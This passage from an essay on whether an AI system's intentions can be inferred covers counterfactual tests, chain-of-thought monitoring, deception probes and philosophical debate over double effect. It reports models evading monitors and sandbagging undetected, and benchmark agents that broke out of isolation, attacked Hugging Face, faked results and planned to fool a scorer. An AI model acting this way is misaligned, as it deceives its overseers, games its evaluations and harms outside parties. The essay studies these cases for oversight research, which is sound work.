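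The study couldn't check whether its conclusions about intention were correct, because the method treats the agent's real intentions as unknown. A car that is rewarded for speed and ignores pedestrians could also get a high quotient, if driving fast is nearly as dangerous as aiming at them. *Towards Responsible AI*, a later thesis that develops the method, warns that a high quotient at a single moment can have other explanations, and that an agent acting at random might get one. It adds a test of commitment, which requires the quotient to stay high from some point onwards for as long as the event is possible but not yet almost certain. This would rule out many flukes, but a car that consistently ignored pedestrians could still pass.

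To use this method, an inspector needs an accurate model of the environment. If the agent is a neural network, she also has to translate it into a policy within that model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they don't know what the agent believes, so they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention.

### The same raid under both measures

The two bomber pilots show how the measures differ. Suppose a pilot who tried as hard as possible to kill the civilians would succeed with probability 0.9, and nobody would die if he stayed at home. Both pilots fly the same raid, which kills the civilians with probability 0.8, so both get a quotient of 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, for those deaths. The quotient depends only on what an agent does and what results from it, so it is the same whether the deaths are an aim or a likely side effect.

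Altered scenarios will distinguish the pilots only if the pilots behave differently in them. If the families moved to another valley, for example, the terror bomber might follow them. Changing the weather over the factory would not help tell the pilots apart. The automatic method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues also keeps only scenarios that still end in the event under investigation, so in the pilots' case it would exclude every raid in which the civilians survived.

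Making an outcome certain does distinguish the two pilots. Suppose that each assigns a utility of -2 to flying and, because both hate killing, -3 to the deaths. The terror bomber assigns 10 to breaking the enemy's morale by killing the civilians, and the tactical bomber assigns 10 to destroying the factory.

| | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Flies the raid | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 |
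| Stays at home, and the civilians die anyway | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 |
| Stays at home, and the factory is destroyed anyway | 0 | 10 |

If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would not fly his mission, but the tactical bomber still would. The terror bomber therefore intended the deaths, even though he gives them a negative score.

The closeness problem remains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley that will stop only if it hits a man on a loop of track. If the model has one variable for hitting him and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends his death too. Adding a separate variable for the enemy's belief would also excuse the terror bomber, as it did in the programs for double effect.

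The choice of variables can also make a careful agent look guilty. Suppose that a tactical bomber values destroying the factory at 10 and subtracts 1 for each civilian death. If he flies high, six people die and his total is 4. If he flies low, only two people die, but he subtracts another 1 for the extra risk to himself, so his total is 7. Staying at home gives him 0, so he flies low. If exactly two people were going to die whatever he did, he would fly high, for a total of 8. Because his behaviour would change, the test would imply that he had intended the two deaths, although he took the risk to save four people.

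We can avoid this result by giving each person a separate variable. The pilot would still fly low to protect the other four if the two who died were certain to die anyway, but he would fly high if those four were certain to survive. The test then gives the right answer, that he intended to keep those four alive. We could also avoid the result by comparing his raid only with staying at home. But the behavioural definition doesn't include that comparison, so an inspector who recorded only the number of deaths would draw the wrong conclusion.

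### Training an agent without the incentive

An engineer can also use the idea behind the test to train an agent so that it has no reason to intend a particular outcome. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from a diagram of causes what an agent could have an incentive to control. Such an incentive requires a chain of arrows from the agent's action, through the thing it would control, to its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if such a chain runs through it. If the engineer breaks the chain, the agent can no longer intend that outcome, at least in the model.

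Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, break the chain by changing how they score the agent's actions during training. They call the part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means the delicate state, or Z. To score an action *a*, they calculate

score(a) = U(a, with Z fixed as a default action would have left it).

The agent therefore gets no credit for any benefit that it produces by changing Z.

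In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Someone is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. The long path earns 1 because the ice cream will have melted, and the short path earns 10 if it is clear. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues instead score every action as if the person were still on the path. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It will benefit from the person's absence but won't act to bring it about, which is close to what double effect requires.

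The same method would keep the terror bomber at home. Scored as if the civilians were alive, his raid would no longer break the enemy's morale and would earn −2. The tactical bomber would earn 10 − 2 = 8 and would still fly. But he would no longer lose 3 points for the deaths, because the new scoring removes any reason to avoid the harm along with any reason to cause it. If he had originally lost 12 points for the deaths, the raid would have earned −4 and he would have stayed at home. Under the new scoring, he would still earn 8 and fly.

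An engineer applying double effect would therefore need a separate check that the harm was in proportion to the good. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for cases in which nobody can say how to score the delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, so they could not have relied on a penalty anyway.

Their second experiment shows that harm can continue after the incentive is gone. They used a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike in which a system recommends articles and users become more interested in the topics they see. An ordinary system gradually makes its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated those tastes as the delicate state. Their scoring slowed the change but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed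 them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that the side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to damage it. They say stability is hard to prove. The calculation is also hard to do for real systems. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish what would have happened to the delicate state under the default action, so an engineer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

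### When the test misleads

An inspector can make an outcome certain in an equation without changing anything else, but this is much harder in practice. Suppose she tells the terror bomber that an earthquake has killed the civilians. He may still fly, because he doubts that an earthquake will break the enemy's morale as a raid would. She would then conclude that he had not intended the deaths, although she had learned only that he didn't think an earthquake would serve his purpose.

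Another exchange with GPT-4 shows a similar problem. A user asked it to translate a French text with instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user repeated the request but added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it, because it stopped helping once he said he already knew.

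Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. On the first, GPT-4 did not realise what the text was about until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not realise the pedestrian was his uncle. The inspector was relying on a causal model that GPT-4 didn't share, and GPT-4 had not intended to teach him anything dangerous. On the second, GPT-4 understood the text from the start. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and harmless, and the extra sentence changed the balance between those goals. In that case, they say, it may have intended to instruct him when it translated the text.

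Neither interpretation supports the inference drawn from the test. In both, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence drew attention to the explosive, not because the user already had the knowledge. To help detect this, the researchers could add a control sentence that names the explosive without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused that request, naming the explosive would be enough to cause the refusal. The researchers still couldn't tell whether naming it had changed how GPT-4 understood the text or changed its goals.

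A more serious problem arises if the agent recognises the test. Suppose an investigator promises to pay Bob whether or not his garage burns, and watches what he does. Bob guesses what she is looking for, and he will lose 5 if she concludes that he wanted the money. Leaving the garage alone gets him 10 − 5 = 5, and burning it gets him 10 − 2 = 8. So he burns it, and she concludes that the payout was only a side effect.

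Bob is still maximising his utility, so he hasn't violated the assumption that the agent is robustly optimal. The investigator meant only to make the payout certain, but she also gave him a reason to deceive her. An agent that adapts badly may be unable to deceive her, but the test is unreliable for such an agent anyway. If an agent adapts well enough for the test to work, it may also be able to deceive her.

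The test can fail even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the terror bomber thinks the report of the civilians' deaths is false, he will fly the raid as planned, and his behaviour will look like the tactical bomber's.

An inspector can reduce these risks by disguising the change or by looking for occasions when the outcome became certain without her intervention. Heavy rain might once have flooded the farmer's field before the reservoir reached the danger mark, and she could check the gate records to see what the controller did next. Such occasions may be rare, and an agent that can't tell when it is being watched may always act as if it is. These limits are one reason researchers also look for evidence of intention inside the model.

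## Reading intentions from a model's reasoning and internals

An intention may be observable even though it isn't part of an agent's behaviour. No instrument records everything that happens in a pilot's brain during a raid, but everything that happens in a language model is a calculation on a computer. The model's developer can store every activation (the numbers that the network computes for each piece of text it reads or writes), replay them, and change them halfway through an answer. So the company that runs the model isn't dealing with the complete black box that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought impossible to verify.

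Someone still has to interpret the recording, because a language model doesn't store its goals as separate data that a checker can look up, as a belief-desire-intention agent does. An inspector can instead read the model's written reasoning, ask the model what it meant to do, or search its activations for a pattern that correlates with a particular aim.

### What a model writes before it acts

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a task before it answers or acts. It is the easiest evidence to use because it is mostly in ordinary language and often contains an explicit goal. Its value depends on whether it includes the factors that actually influenced the model's behavior.

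Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. An inspector who relied on either model's reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

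Both models date from early 2025, and a hint is a small influence. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but a long plan is harder to carry out without writing it down. Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that models lost much of their ability when they couldn't write out their reasoning, and that the most sophisticated deception known in them relied on written reasoning. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence that a model has an intention than that it lacks one. If a model writes that it means to mislead a user, few people would dispute what it is doing, but a model that writes nothing of the kind may still have that aim and not need to write about it.

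Silence in a model's reasoning is even harder to interpret with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* explains that OpenAI tested the model both without interfering and while giving it an incentive to evade the monitors. In the tests with the incentive, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

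A model that can evade a monitor when asked may not be inclined to do so otherwise. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but to the extent that such flags depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that reveals less there would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

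Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra can also control its chain of thought better than Sol, scoring 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of this control, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. The more a model can control its chain of thought, the more that text resembles testimony, which a witness can adapt to the listener.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped architecture, in which the network passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until no human could read a model's reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025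 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much a chain of thought can reveal about an agent's intentions beyond what its behaviour shows. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

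Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than at the more obvious goal of stealing the answers. Working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and reasoned.

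Part of their evidence is that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, so they had little need to steal them. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the flag in an unintended way. Many also thought that their task was impossible to solve as intended, which the benchmark's creators estimate is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. For these agents, information about the scorer was more useful than a flag, because it might help them fake a proper solution.

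The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and they could have got full marks by handing in the flags they had. An observer who knew this but saw only their behaviour would have struggled to explain why they carried on. As with Alice's poker hand, the same actions fit different aims depending on what the agent believes, and here the chain of thought showed what the agents believed.

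Wijk and colleagues also had AI systems label the apparent reasons of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
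| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two figures are too close to show which motive mattered more, so that conclusion relies on a further judgement, also made by an AI system, about each agent's primary motive. The system judged that around 60 per cent of agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. These categories overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues say that the two motives were often ambiguous, and that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

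The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. The analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. For example, one agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them in some of its analysis.

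They also couldn't change the circumstances to see whether the agents would still attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model behind most of the agents. OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word, so readers of their report can't repeat the analysis.

The agents' reasoning seems to have been candid. At least 20 per cent of the agents were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found no similar interest in disguising their thoughts. Some agents wrote plainly that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and continued anyway. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that nearly all the sampled agents were interested in the scorer, though less safe to conclude that this was the main motive for most of them.

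It is unclear whether the agents wanted the answers or the scorer's secrets, but for double effect this matters less, because either way they broke in as a means of getting them. Hundreds of agents worked for hours to get access, so it would be hard to describe the break-in as a side effect of something else.

### Asking the model

Language models readily answer Anscombe's question "Why?". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether such answers depend on anything besides the conversation so far.

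In one experiment, he showed Claude a sentence about a crooked painting, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in Claude's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. He then repeated the experiment, but added the pattern of activations associated with bread to the model's processing of the earlier text. The text of the conversation was the same, but the model now tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

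The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the visible text, as a genuine report of an intention must. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either version. A trace that usually accompanies an intention to say something was enough to make the model claim it had intended the word, much as a person with a false memory might sincerely confess. The ability is also unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey planted a concept in a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

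Even a model that can report its intentions accurately may choose not to. Smith and colleagues note that when researchers have trained a model to lie, they can often expose it by asking whether it has just lied. They take this as a sign that the lying wasn't very strategic, and don't expect more capable models to confess so easily. A model that is keeping up a lie may also lie when questioned further.

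### Looking for deception in the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that sorts a model's activations into categories, such as honest and deceptive, so it does not rely on what the model writes. Researchers train it on labelled examples to find which combination of activations distinguishes the two groups.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple cases, such as statements a model made after being told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model conceals that it has traded shares on inside information. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

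They did not think this was good enough to be a robust defence. One difficulty is that most flags would be wrong if deception were rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, the probe would flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, along with about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. The probe could still help an inspector decide which responses to examine, but a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that a response was deceptive.

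For a probe to work on new cases, something similar must also happen in the network whenever the model deceives. Smith and colleagues describe the easiest case, in which a particular feature has to be active in every deception. At the other extreme, they imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers, some of which might be lies, with nothing inside the table to distinguish them from the others. A chess program that searches through possible moves is a more realistic example. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, but each comes from a separate search and nothing inside the program represents a discovered attack. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but a probe might find nothing to detect. If a model's deception were like this, the aim behind it would be a real pattern in Dennett's sense but would have no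 single location in the network.

### Examples that nobody knows how to label

Researchers could test whether deception has a common mechanism if they had enough examples that they could confidently label as deception. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish something. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model was trying to do, which is what the detector was supposed to determine.

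Labeling errors can make a worse detector look better. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but in 80 of them the model was only playing a role. A detector of role-play would catch 80 of the 100, while a perfect detector of deceptive intent would catch only 20, so the researchers would reject the perfect detector.

Labelling is hard partly because a reflex can look like a strategy. A stick insect misleads birds just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about how her opponent will react, and would act differently if that belief changed. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think this model is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player, since it has no apparent interest in what Alice believes.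 They raise the same doubt about well-known models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Before using any such example to check a detector, a researcher has to run a counterfactual test on it, varying the situation to see whether the behaviour changes with the other party's beliefs.

Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model intends to deceive. Models are usually reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages it. MASK, a benchmark that xAI adopted in a draft of its risk management framework, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and only the agent knows that there has been an incident. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and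 steady voice, as a novelist might, so it may have been writing a character who lies without trying to deceive anyone itself.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such instructions in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller model, found most of the MASK scenarios much less plausible than instructions from real users. Because that question might itself have suggested that the instructions were fake, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a more neutral one: what job did the person who wrote the instructions probably have? It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer for MASK, but rarely for the real instructions. This suggests that the model can recognise the fiction, but not that it was thinking about it when it answered the President.

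The insider-trading scenario has the same problem. The model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona, and its lie to its boss may be part of the role. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on this scenario, among others, so the probe's high score may partly measure how well it detects a deceptive character.

Instructions can also change what a model believes, so that a false statement becomes an honest one. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. When they told it that it could stop role-playing, it usually still said it was Qwen, and gave up the claim only after long questioning with strong evidence or under contrived prompts. When the original instruction was to *pretend* to be Qwen, it readily said it was Gemini again. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am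 Qwen" was an honest statement, even though it would be natural to label it a lie because Gemini normally gives its real name.

A more natural attempt to provoke a lie also produced results that were hard to interpret. In an early version of a test by Kretschmar and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question, claims that the right answer will help him build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. If the model knows the answer and gives a wrong one, it seems to be deceiving him for a good cause. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan, which someone trying to deceive him wouldn't usually do. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely refusing to help while still giving the single letter he demanded, but they admit that it may have been trying to deceive him and failed to hide it.

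Labels can be wrong even when a model's beliefs are clear. In another MASK scenario, an assistant for a church knows that the building has rodents. When a visitor asked whether the staff knew about any rodents, one model admitted that they did, but invented a pest control company and claimed that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK marked the reply as honest because it checks only whether the reply is truthful about the staff's knowledge of the rodents.

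### Looking for falsehood instead of intent

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by using a definition of lying that does not require an intent to deceive. Under such a definition, a speaker lies by asserting something they believe is false. For example, a boy with chocolate around his mouth can lie by denying that he ate the cake, even if he knows that nobody will believe him. Kretschmar and colleagues use this kind of definition for models. A detector then has to establish only what the model believes, not what it was trying to achieve.

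Smith and colleagues see advantages in this. Examples should be easier to collect, because it is presumably easier to get a model to state a known falsehood than to deceive strategically. They also suggest that a good detector of known falsehoods would catch strategic deception. On its own, the detector could miss some cases, because people can deceive without stating anything false. The biased loan summaries, for example, might have misled their reader through tone alone. But an inspector could ask follow-up questions, as Smith and colleagues propose. If she asked the model whether nationality had affected a summary, it would have to admit the bias or state a falsehood that the detector could catch.

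The same three difficulties apply here in a weaker form. Training can make a model produce a false sentence by reflex, regardless of what it believes. When a model plays a character, it is unclear whether the character's lines count as false statements by the model, even when the character is telling the truth. Researchers still have to check that the model's belief hasn't changed between conversations.

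This approach suits a rule against lying better than it suits double effect. The two bomber pilots have the same beliefs about their raid, including that it will kill the civilians, so even a perfect detector of beliefs would find no difference between them.

Beliefs are also hard to isolate. As Smith and colleagues point out, we can often tell what an animal believes from what it does, because we can assume it wants to eat, escape, fight or mate. We know much less about what a language model wants, and in a plain conversation it only talks, so there may be no other behavior to check its statements against.

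### Other ways to get reliable examples

Another option is to label examples from the chain of thought, counting a response as deceptive if the model wrote that it meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this for the models of 2025. But every deceptive example would then contain text about deceiving, and a probe might learn to recognise that text. It would score perfectly but detect nothing that reading the transcript wouldn't. Deception that the model never wrote about would be labelled honest. If later models reveal less in their reasoning, as Astra does, the honest labels will become less reliable.

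Researchers could also train a belief into a model, so that they know in advance what it believes. They write many documents that treat an invented fact as true and continue the model's training on them. The model doesn't always take on the belief, especially if the fact is implausible, so they still have to test for it as they would for any other. If they then train the model to hide the belief, they lose the easiest test, which is to ask. One partial solution is to plant a belief that affects other behaviour. For instance, a model that believes its user is a woman may give different advice even while it refuses to reveal that belief.

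It is also possible that probes trained on simple deception will work on complicated deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that nobody could currently show it, and that a company is unlikely to pause a valuable system because of an unproven alarm.

### Testing a detector without labelling each lie

Smith and colleagues themselves offer the most promising defense of detectors, which is to test them in games that reward lying. Two equally good players should each win about half the time. If one of them gets the detector and then wins 600 of 1,000 games, the detector must be supplying useful information. The test doesn't require anyone to decide which statements were deceptive. Role-play is also less of a worry, because a bluff only helps if the other player believes it.

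The test has to rule out simpler explanations for a detector's success. In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly have the role of werewolves and have to lie about it. A detector could score well by recognising that role from a player's activations, without detecting any lies. Smith and colleagues would therefore try the detector on different games. They also found that current models may struggle to lie without a private space to reason in. If the opponent could read the model's reasoning, it would probably spot the lies anyway, so the detector would have to do better than a reader of the text.

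Agents that act in the world may provide clearer examples than conversation does. Smith and colleagues were hopeful about such cases but warned that they can have even more competing explanations. The agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to meet Smith and colleagues' standard for strategic deception. They planned to appear to have obtained their flags properly, and they adapted the plan to what they thought the scorer would see. Those that had already seen the flag looked for ways to erase the evidence, while others avoided seeing the flag. At least 96 of the records contain faked results, apparently from small trials of the technique.

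Because OpenAI has withdrawn the model behind most of those agents, its activations are hard to study. The examples also include pages of reasoning about how to fool the scorer, so a researcher who tested a probe on them would have to show that it was responding to the plan and not to the agents' written description of it.

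## Whether permissibility depends on intention at all

The tests and detectors described so far all try to establish what an agent intended. An inspector would not need them if an agent's intention made no difference to what it may do. Markoč holds this view, and so rejects the first step of the argument about machines. Many philosophers agree with him. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) writes that moral philosophers generally accepted that intention was relevant until about 40 years earlier, but that double effect was probably now a minority view. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he saw several papers by junior philosophers that dismissed double effect in a footnote.

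These critics accept that intention matters in special cases, such as when someone breaks a promise to act only with a certain intention. They deny what Markoč calls non-derivative relevance, the idea that an intention to harm is itself a reason an act is forbidden, not just a sign of some other reason.

### A pilot who asks for advice

The best-known argument that permissibility does not depend on intention comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In "Self-Defense" (1991), she imagines a pilot who has been ordered to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks us whether he may. If double effect is right, we have to answer that it depends on his intention. He may drop the bombs if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children and terrify the enemy. Thomson thinks it absurd that a pilot should settle the question by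 examining his own intentions.

Saemi (2009), in *Intention and permissibility*, follows the philosopher Matthew Hanser in setting out the argument in two steps:

1. It would generally be absurd for someone who wants to act permissibly to consider, while he is deciding, what intention he would be acting with.
2. So whether he acts permissibly can't generally depend on his intention.

Saemi denies the first step. Like Anscombe, he thinks the intention behind an action is usually a wider description of what the person is doing. The pilot can ask whether he is attacking a legitimate target, and whether that target is important enough to justify the deaths, without examining his own mind.

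McMahan points out that a pilot who wants to act permissibly usually hasn't settled on an intention yet, because his intention will depend on what he concludes he may do. The terror bomber already has a reason for bombing, so he might be asking whether he may bomb for that reason. Thomson would agree that terrifying the enemy can't justify killing children, so it makes sense to tell the bomber no.

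If Bratman is right that an intention is part of a plan, it also affects what the pilot will do later, such as whether he comes back if the civilians survive. The two pilots would then be asking about different courses of action that begin with the same raid. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) similarly argues that we shouldn't treat a means as a self-contained option that an agent might have chosen for different reasons. Otherwise, agents would often have reason to take the first step towards a goal they don't intend to pursue further.

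Mentioning intention when giving advice isn't always absurd, either. Suppose Kant's man in financial difficulty asks whether he may promise to repay a loan. "Only if you intend to repay it" is a good answer. Markoč shares Thomson's conclusion but also thinks this argument for it fails.

### A husband and a doctor

In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is surely permissible for him to give it to her. If she is right, his intention to kill his wife doesn't make the act impermissible.

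McMahan replies that Alfred may give his wife the cure he mistakes for poison if his intention is acceptable, but not in order to kill her. Thomson stipulates that Alfred would give it to her only to kill her, so McMahan's answer may seem to imply that she must be left to die. But McMahan thinks that what Alfred may do depends on what he could do, not on what he is willing to do. Refusing to act well doesn't give someone permission to do the best of the things he is willing to do.

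Alfred's false belief also complicates the example. Even a loving husband who reasonably thought the cure was poison would have no good reason, as far as he knew, to give it to his wife. McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given the facts, given the available evidence and given what the agent believes, so he thinks the question of whether Alfred acts permissibly has no single answer.

Thomson's 1999 example of a doctor avoids this complication. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, quotes her description of a suffering patient. The only available doctor would inject a lethal drug in order to cause death, or can't be sure that she intends only to relieve the pain. On Thomson's reading of double effect, the doctor may not proceed, so the patient must go on suffering. Thomson thinks this can't be right.

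This case is harder to answer. McMahan could again say that the doctor may inject the drug to relieve the pain. But that doesn't help a doctor who can't tell what she intends, and a machine whose intention is indeterminate would be in a similar position. The patient would suffer because of a fact about the doctor that doesn't change what the drug does to him.

The philosopher Frances Kamm uses medical cases to argue that a doctor may sometimes intend a patient's death. Doctors may deliberately cause a patient temporary pain if nothing else will keep him from falling into a permanent coma. If death is sometimes a lesser harm than the one it prevents, they may deliberately cause death too. Frugé notes that this argument is less plausible for the bombers, because their raid harms some people and benefits others. The medical cases may therefore show only that double effect needs an exception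 when the person harmed is also the one who benefits.

### Guiding a decision and criticising it

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that intention usually doesn't affect whether an act is permissible, and he tries to explain why it seems to. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) separates the permissibility of an act from the agent's reasons for doing it. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains this as a distinction between two questions. Someone deciding what to do asks whether she may do it, and for Scanlon she may if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. Someone judging her decision asks whether she considered the right things in the right way. If a man breaks a promise for selfish reasons, his selfishness is a fault in how he decided, but what normally makes the act wrong is that he had promised. Scanlon thinks double effect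 is appealing because we confuse these two questions.

In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon considers killing one person so that surgeons can use his organs to save five others. He argues that the killing is wrong because saving the five doesn't justify an exception to the rule against killing, not because the killer intends the death.

The blog post *intention and impermissibility* (2007) describes Scanlon's general strategy for making this point, which is to take an act that seems wrong because of a bad intention, imagine that the agent was merely careless, and see whether the act is still wrong. For example, if you have good grounds to think your neighbour is trying to kill his wife, it is wrong to buy him poison, even without thinking. This shows that some acts would be wrong without the bad intention, but not that a bad intention can never make an act wrong. The bombers' shared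 raid is a better test. If we replace the terror bomber's aim with the tactical bomber's, many people think the raid becomes permissible.

Saemi sets out Scanlon's argument like this:

1. Principles that guide deliberation determine whether an act is permissible.
2. Those principles are generally independent of the agent's intention.
3. So the agent's intention doesn't affect whether the act is permissible.

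A defender of double effect can deny the second premise, because "do not kill civilians in order to terrify the enemy" could guide a commander choosing between plans. Hanser instead distinguishes a kind of act from a particular performance of it. People may generally close doors, but someone who slams a door and wakes a baby acts impermissibly in closing it. For Hanser, an agent acts permissibly only if there is a good reason for the act and he acts on it. Scanlon's principles could then determine which kinds of act are permissible, but not whether a particular agent acted permissibly.

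Saemi objects that Hanser's view forbids too much. It implies that a man who sticks pins in a doll because he believes this will kill his enemy acts impermissibly, even though he harms nobody. Saemi thinks an agent acts impermissibly if he intentionally does something of a forbidden kind without also intentionally doing something that justifies it. His example is a man who maliciously burns his neighbour's cornfield and unknowingly creates a firebreak that saves a town from a forest fire. Saving the town might justify burning the field, but the man didn't save it intentionally. Alfred, by contrast, acts permissibly because he isn't killing anyone.

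Saemi also rejects the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. He thinks both pilots kill the civilians intentionally, since both know what their bombs will do. But only the tactical bomber also intentionally destroys a legitimate target, which Saemi assumes can justify the deaths. An inspector who adopted this view would still have to know what the agent was trying to do, but she would look for a justifying aim and wouldn't need to rule out every harmful one.

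### Prediction and meaning

Scanlon accepts that intention can matter indirectly. An intention has what he calls predictive significance if it affects what is likely to happen. For example, someone who breaks a promise in order to hurt you may well try to hurt you again.

This view suits a machine's inspector, because she mostly wants to know what the machine will do. She needs to know that the second reservoir controller will let the town flood once there is a bank round the farmer's field, but not whether it really wants to ruin the farmer. If two controllers would act alike in every situation, she has no reason on this view to treat them differently. Her task is still difficult, because she has to predict what a controller will do in situations she hasn't seen.

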